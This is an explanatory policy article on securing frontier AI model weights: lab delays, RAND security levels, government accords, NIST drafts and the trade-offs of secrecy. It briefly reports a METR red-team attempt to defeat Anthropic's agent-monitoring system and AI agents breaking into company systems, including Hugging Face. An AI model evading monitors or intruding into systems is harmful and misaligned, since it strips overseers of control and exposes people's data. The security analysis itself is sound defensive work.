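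On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research is continuing.

This is the clearest public case of a leading laboratory giving up training time partly for security. A delay at this stage helps more than a delay before release, because a thief can steal the weights as soon as they exist. In six weeks, engineers can remove stray copies, reduce the number of people with access and close unnecessary connections.

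Anthropic can't rebuild a data centre or replace its chips during the delay, so that time is better suited to bringing the company fully up to SL3 than to reaching SL4. Amodei's announcement also doesn't help with the models Anthropic already has, including the internal one more capable than Mythos 5. Those weights stay where they are while the company improves its defences.

### Where outsiders have tested the defences

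Most of what the public knows about laboratory security comes from the laboratories. The table lists Anthropic's promises and reports separately from outside tests whose results are public.

| Part of the defences | Promise | What Anthropic reports | Public result from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Controls at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security keys and temporary, two-person approval | None known |
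| Outgoing data | Lower limits over time | Limits in place, outbound traffic blocked by default | None known |
| Isolation | Some models in isolated environments soon | Prototypes without matching physical security | None known |
| Monitoring of AI agents | Complete records of critical work by January 2027 | Partial coverage | Several new weaknesses found |
| Business systems | General hardening by July 2027 | A limited intrusion | Outsiders got in |

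In February and March 2026, a member of METR's staff spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the tester found several new vulnerabilities and that the company had fixed only some of them by August. Anthropic invited the test and published its broad result, which is more than most companies do. But a real attacker could have found the same gaps, and three weeks is well within the time RAND assumes even a lone professional hacker would have.

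Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said in October 2026 that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours. The intrusion was not part of an arranged test. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* reports that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

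The incident is evidence that a small team with AI agents can get into part of a leading laboratory quickly. It is weak evidence about the security of the weights, which a company can guard much more strictly than its payroll. The agents did not reach the weights, but nothing public suggests that they seriously tried, so the weights' defences may not have been tested.

Still, a breach that exposes no weights can make it easier to steal them later. An intelligence agency could use stolen salary records to identify employees who might accept a bribe. It could also learn from internal messages who approves access and how colleagues write to each other, which would help it choose targets and impersonate a co-worker more convincingly.

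Anthropic also pays outside specialists to attack its systems and has had auditors examine its design. Its account of ASL-3 reports that early audits led to "important suggestions" for improving the controls. The company holds several standard security certificates, such as ISO 27001, for which auditors check that a company manages its risks in an orderly way. These certificates help customers judge whether a company takes security seriously, but they are not meant to predict whether a hundred professionals with a year and $10 million could steal a particular file.

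## Who should build, certify and pay for higher security?

Today, a laboratory that raises its security mostly sets its own target, pays for the work and judges whether it has succeeded. No law requires it to reach a particular level on RAND's scale. Some proposals would leave companies in charge but have them prepare earlier. Others would have the US government build secure sites, or have standards bodies write rules that customers and regulators could enforce.

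### Duties in force today

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord on AI safety with the White House. On 3 December they agreed on dates for putting it into practice (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| What each company agreed to do | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
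| Bring in an auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for introducing technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for these controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

The accord is voluntary, though Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that it leaves room for later federal legislation. A company has to hire its auditor by the end of December, but Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing.

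A company could also meet all five commitments without making its weights any harder to steal. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to monitor models' alignment and "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such controls might have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

The June executive order on testing is voluntary too, though the law firm Skadden thinks it could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). For now, the administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, a policy the vice president praised when the accord was announced (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Congress is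 still debating bills to regulate frontier AI, and none is binding yet.

The European Union's AI Act is binding and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't tie "adequate" to RAND's levels. Companies that follow the accompanying voluntary code of practice name the attackers they intend to stop, who must include insiders and non-state outsiders. That is close to the aim of SL3.

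California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering, and to follow what they publish. Each developer still chooses how strong its protection is, so it can comply with this part of the law by publishing a weak plan and following it.

### Building the slow parts first

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to prepare for SL5 before they need it. It began in March 2025 as a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a core team that leads about 100 technical specialists from AI laboratories, government and data-centre operators. A separate group of security executives advises on direction.

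The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 within six months of choosing to, but doesn't ask them to run at that level now. It aims to make this possible by 2028 or 2029. Laboratories would therefore start early on whatever takes years, such as suitable buildings, chips and vetted staff, and leave the quicker changes until later. The task force also plans to build prototypes of new security measures and to propose joint research with government agencies such as DARPA, the US military's research agency.

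Preparing a new data centre for SL5 from the start can save money. As a hypothetical example, if preparation added $500 million to the cost of construction and rebuilding an unprepared data centre later cost $2 billion, preparing early would be cheaper on average when the chance of needing SL5 was above 25 per cent. The threshold would be lower still if one counted the years the weights would be exposed during rebuilding.

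A weakness of the plan is that someone has to decide to use the option in time. If a laboratory waits until a finished model turns out to be dangerous, the model could spend six months under weaker protection. The laboratory could avoid this by deciding before training starts, but would then have to accept the costs of SL5 based on a forecast.

The option may also arrive too late. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, predicts that on the default path, AI systems will probably automate AI research before any laboratory reaches SL5. Anthropic thinks its systems could do this as soon as early 2027. If they did, and SL5 became available in 2028 or 2029, the world's most valuable models would go without it for roughly one to three years.

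### A sprint led by the government

Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, doubts that companies will do enough on their own and gives two reasons in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. First, a company suffers only part of the harm from a breach. A backdoor that a foreign state planted in a model for wartime use, for example, would not affect the company's peacetime profits. Second, a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't.

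Nevo proposes a national programme over the next two to three years, led by the White House's National Security Council and its science office. It would have the same basic aim as the task force, which is to make SL5 available without requiring anyone to use it immediately. But the government would do much of the work, including building the sites in three steps:

1. Government agencies study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, including whether they could convert existing buildings.
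2. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy funds or runs small pilot sites. These run finished models but don't pretrain new ones. They could also shelter a model that turned out to need stronger protection after training.
3. The government and industry build full-scale SL5 facilities. The government owns them, and partnerships operate them much as they do the Energy Department's national laboratories.

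Nevo estimates that the third step would cost tens of billions of dollars. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that more than $500 billion has gone into new AI data centres in the United States. A $20 billion programme would equal about 4 per cent of that sum, and a $90 billion programme about 18 per cent. The facilities would also provide computing power that someone would otherwise have to buy, so the extra cost of security would be less than the programme's full cost.

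Part of the programme would give companies help they can't buy. Federal agencies would develop ways to vet AI staff, perhaps with exceptions to employment law like those Nevo sees in the nuclear industry. Key employees would get security clearances faster, so that intelligence agencies could warn them about planned attacks. The government would also release technology to prevent tampering and signal leaks, including some it has so far kept to itself. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's security, also thinks companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and government expertise (Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

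Nevo suggests that the government also secure the hardware supply chain by mapping where every important component comes from, approving trusted suppliers and perhaps keeping a national reserve of critical AI parts, modelled on the country's oil reserve. A laboratory that found tampered hardware could then replace it from the reserve without waiting for a new order.

These measures don't depend on one another, and Nevo thinks each is worth doing even without a national programme. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 already included high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies and a centre for sharing information about AI threats, according to Converge Digest's *America's AI Action Plan Prioritizes Infrastructure and Semiconductor Revitalization*. Government data centres would not protect the sites where private laboratories train their models, although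 builders could learn from them.

### What existing standards leave out

Certifying a data centre requires a standard to certify it against. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) reviewed widely used security standards, including NIST's catalogue of controls and ISO 27001, to see how they apply to a site where one company trains frontier models. It found that none was designed for AI training, although they work well in the settings they were written for and much of their content still applies.

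| Area | What is different in AI training |
|---|---|
| Network traffic | Most of it passes between machines inside the site, often with nowhere to inspect it |
| Saved progress | A checkpoint, saved so that training can resume after a fault, is also a portable copy of the model |
| Management systems | An intruder who controls the tools for running servers remotely could spread through the whole cluster |
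| Suppliers | Few companies make the hardware, so buyers have little power to demand better security |
| Response to an attack | Ordinary monitoring tools may be too slow for the traffic, and stopping a run wastes costly computing time |

Each checkpoint an AI laboratory stores is another file worth stealing, so keeping more of them can make theft easier. An auditor who treats checkpoints as ordinary backups might check only that they work and that the company keeps enough of them. FAI recommends guarding the places that store them as strictly as the most sensitive systems.

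The industry also has no shared terms for incidents such as weight theft or tampering with a training run. FAI proposes to fill the gaps with overlays, which adapt an existing standard to a new setting, starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems. The draft SL5 standard takes a similar approach. Adapting a standard is quicker than writing a new one, and auditors already know the underlying controls.

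The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wants a security standard developed in phases. The first phase would collect current best practice, and later phases would be strict enough to stop sophisticated states. Governments could require the standard when they buy AI services or approve chip exports, and companies could use it to show insurers, investors and customers how secure they are. Requiring it for chip exports would help secure data centres outside the West, which IAPS considers especially vulnerable.

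A standard also has to reflect attacks that have happened, and companies don't always report them. IAPS cites a significant breach at OpenAI in 2023, which the company didn't report to the authorities because it judged the attacker was acting alone. IAPS therefore recommends that AI companies and governments share information about incidents and near misses. Reporting would help other laboratories defend themselves, though companies may hesitate if a report could become public or lead to a lawsuit.

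### NIST's first draft

The AI Action Plan assigned the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST to lead the work on new standards for high-security AI data centres (ANSI, *White House Releases New AI Action Plan*, 2025). NIST published its first draft, SP 800-239, on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. Guo and Tomlinson wrote the draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), for NIST's information technology laboratory and CAISI, the NIST centre that also tests models.

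Guo and Tomlinson compare an AI data centre with a scientific supercomputer, for which NIST already has security guidance, and look for threats the guidance misses. One is malicious code in firmware, which can remain after the owner reinstalls the operating system or replaces the disks. Another is AI agents, which they also count as insiders. They mention that some high-security sites can limit how fast data enters and leaves.

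NIST's draft is far less strict than the draft SL5 standard. In it, Guo and Tomlinson describe training across several data centres as useful but exposed to interception, whereas the SL5 draft bans direct links between weight enclaves. NIST's draft also covers only computers, networks and storage, and leaves buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to a related project. It analyses threats and offers basic recommendations, so an auditor couldn't yet use it to certify a site.

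Following the draft is voluntary, but it could become mandatory for some companies. The law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that federal contractors already have to follow NIST's main catalogue of controls, and thinks the finished guidance could enter contracts in the same way. The government could then enforce it without a new law, though companies without federal contracts could still ignore it.

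CAISI is also working on a broader framework for an AI data-centre security standard. The programme for NIST's July workshop listed a talk by Tomlinson on the framework, in the same session as talks on RAND's SL3 standard and the SL5 overlay. These documents could eventually form a series of steps, with NIST's guidance as the lowest. That would be useful because a company could get credit for reaching SL3 while it prepared for the higher levels.

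### How soon SL5 could be ready

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. Nevo later wrote that the US would be years away from being able to protect AI systems from states, even if its national security came to depend on doing so tomorrow. The task force's target of 2028 or 2029 is compatible with both judgements but leaves little room for delay. If the national programme began in January 2027 and took two to three years, it would finish between January 2029 and January 2030.

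The dates also refer to different achievements. The task force and Nevo want SL5 to be available as an option, which requires less than a working facility full of researchers. RAND's 2026 design for a secure site that only runs finished models could be ready sooner because it avoids the hardest problems of training. A target of 2028 or 2029 looks realistic for such a site but optimistic for large training runs, since the necessary chips don't exist yet and companies may first have to find new ways to train across separate sites.

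### The cost of going slower

According to Mehta, Rosen thinks better security would require companies to isolate their systems, control their supply chains more strictly and restrict employees' access to sensitive information. These measures could slow research, and a laboratory might reasonably fear that its rivals would overtake it.

The best reply is that a laboratory can also lose its lead to theft. Suppose a laboratory is nine months ahead of a foreign rival, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival's government will steal its best model in the next two years and eliminate the lead. On average, the laboratory loses 4.5 months of its lead. Now suppose strict security cuts the chance of theft to 10 per cent but slows research by 10 per cent. Over the two years, the laboratory loses 2.4 months to the slowdown and, on average, about 0.7 months to theft. The total is about 3.1 months,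 so it is better off. If security slowed research by 20 per cent instead, the total loss would be about 5.2 months, and the laboratory would be worse off than without the added security.

These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument depends on how large the slowdown is. Anthropic has built isolated prototype environments to measure the slowdown in its own work. Publishing the result would do more to settle the dispute than further argument about whether security is worthwhile.

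A laboratory has less reason to pay for strict security when its nearest rival is another American company that doesn't. It bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to the country. A rule that applied to all American companies would remove this disadvantage among them. It wouldn't slow foreign laboratories, but strict security would at least stop them from catching up by theft. The strongest reason for public money is that taxpayers would be paying for protection that benefits them and that companies have too little reason to buy.

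### Who would check the result

Under the accord, companies put their own controls in place and then submit them to internal and independent outside reviews (Hindustan Times, *Self-policing, internal checks*, 2026). The draft SL5 standard would also let a company's security officers certify its buildings. An outside auditor is more independent, but is chosen and paid by the company and may want to be hired again.

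Supporters of self-certification can argue that a company's own staff understand its systems best, and that government accreditation could take too long for facilities that change every few months. These are good reasons to let the company do the first inspection, but weaker reasons to let it make the final certification decision, especially when it uses the certificate to reassure the public or win government contracts.

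Paperwork can't show whether an attack would succeed, so Nevo wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to run test attacks on strategically important AI systems every quarter, using previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. Some tests would start with an employee's credentials, to find out what a rogue insider could do. AI companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

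Such tests would come much closer to measuring what RAND's levels are meant to predict, but one year without a successful attack would prove little. A system that falls to one in five attacks of a certain kind would still survive a year of four independent tests about 41 per cent of the time. Over three years, or twelve tests, that chance would drop to about 7 per cent. Testing several similar sites could provide the evidence sooner.

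The agencies would also learn how to break into the country's most important AI companies. Even a company that trusted them would worry that someone might steal the findings. One safeguard would be to give the full results only to the company and a small oversight body, and publish only whether the site passed.

### Secrecy and the concentration of power

Stricter security limits who can see a model, and so excludes some people who might find its faults. Under Nevo's plan, only vetted people whose work is needed to operate a full-scale SL5 facility could enter it. If a laboratory also kept its best model off the internet, outside researchers might not be able to send it a question. A few executives and officials could then control a very capable system that almost nobody else could examine.

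ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. The signatories argued that members of Congress needed to read it while writing AI laws, and that the public must be able to oversee the government's use of its power to review models.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that weak security also spreads power unfairly, because it gives the model to whoever is best at stealing it, most likely a foreign intelligence agency. Most outside researchers don't need the weights. They could send questions through a controlled connection, and those who study a model's inner workings could submit code for the laboratory to check and run inside the enclave.

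That answers the objection about research better than the one about power. A company can refuse researchers' requests, or approve only friendly ones, and use SL5 as a respectable excuse. Lawmakers could require the company to admit independent evaluators and let them publish their conclusions after removing details that would help a thief. They could also require public rules on who may use the model and for what, since these rules wouldn't reveal how the facility is secured.

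Even a perfect SL5 facility wouldn't protect a model from misuse by a government that owned the facility, because RAND's scale assumes that a laboratory's own government is not the attacker. Private ownership keeps the weights out of government custody but leaves companies to pay for security. The government could share that cost without taking custody of every leading model if it only funded the security work and tested the result.

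### Whether a delay is enough

Some security experts think no defence can stop a leading state that is determined to steal a model. IAPS reports that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems, so a private company with thousands of employees seems unlikely to keep them out.

But IAPS also considers weights unusually easy to defend because they are so large, whereas a spy in a government office may need to take only a few pages. Past breaches are therefore better evidence that a state could enter a laboratory's network than that it could get a whole model out. They also give good reason to expect that algorithmic insights, which are small, will be harder to protect than weights.

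A more modest goal for SL5 is to delay theft until the model matters less. Because algorithms improve quickly, a state that stole a model two years after training would gain much less than one that stole it on the day training finished.

Even protecting a model for two years is demanding. To have a 90 per cent chance of preventing its theft over that period, a laboratory would need to hold the risk to about 5 per cent a year. A company that trained two new frontier models a year would usually have four to protect at once, and the newest would always be the most attractive to thieves. Delaying theft helps less with abilities that stay dangerous, such as designing a biological weapon, unless governments use the time to prepare vaccines, detection systems or other defences.
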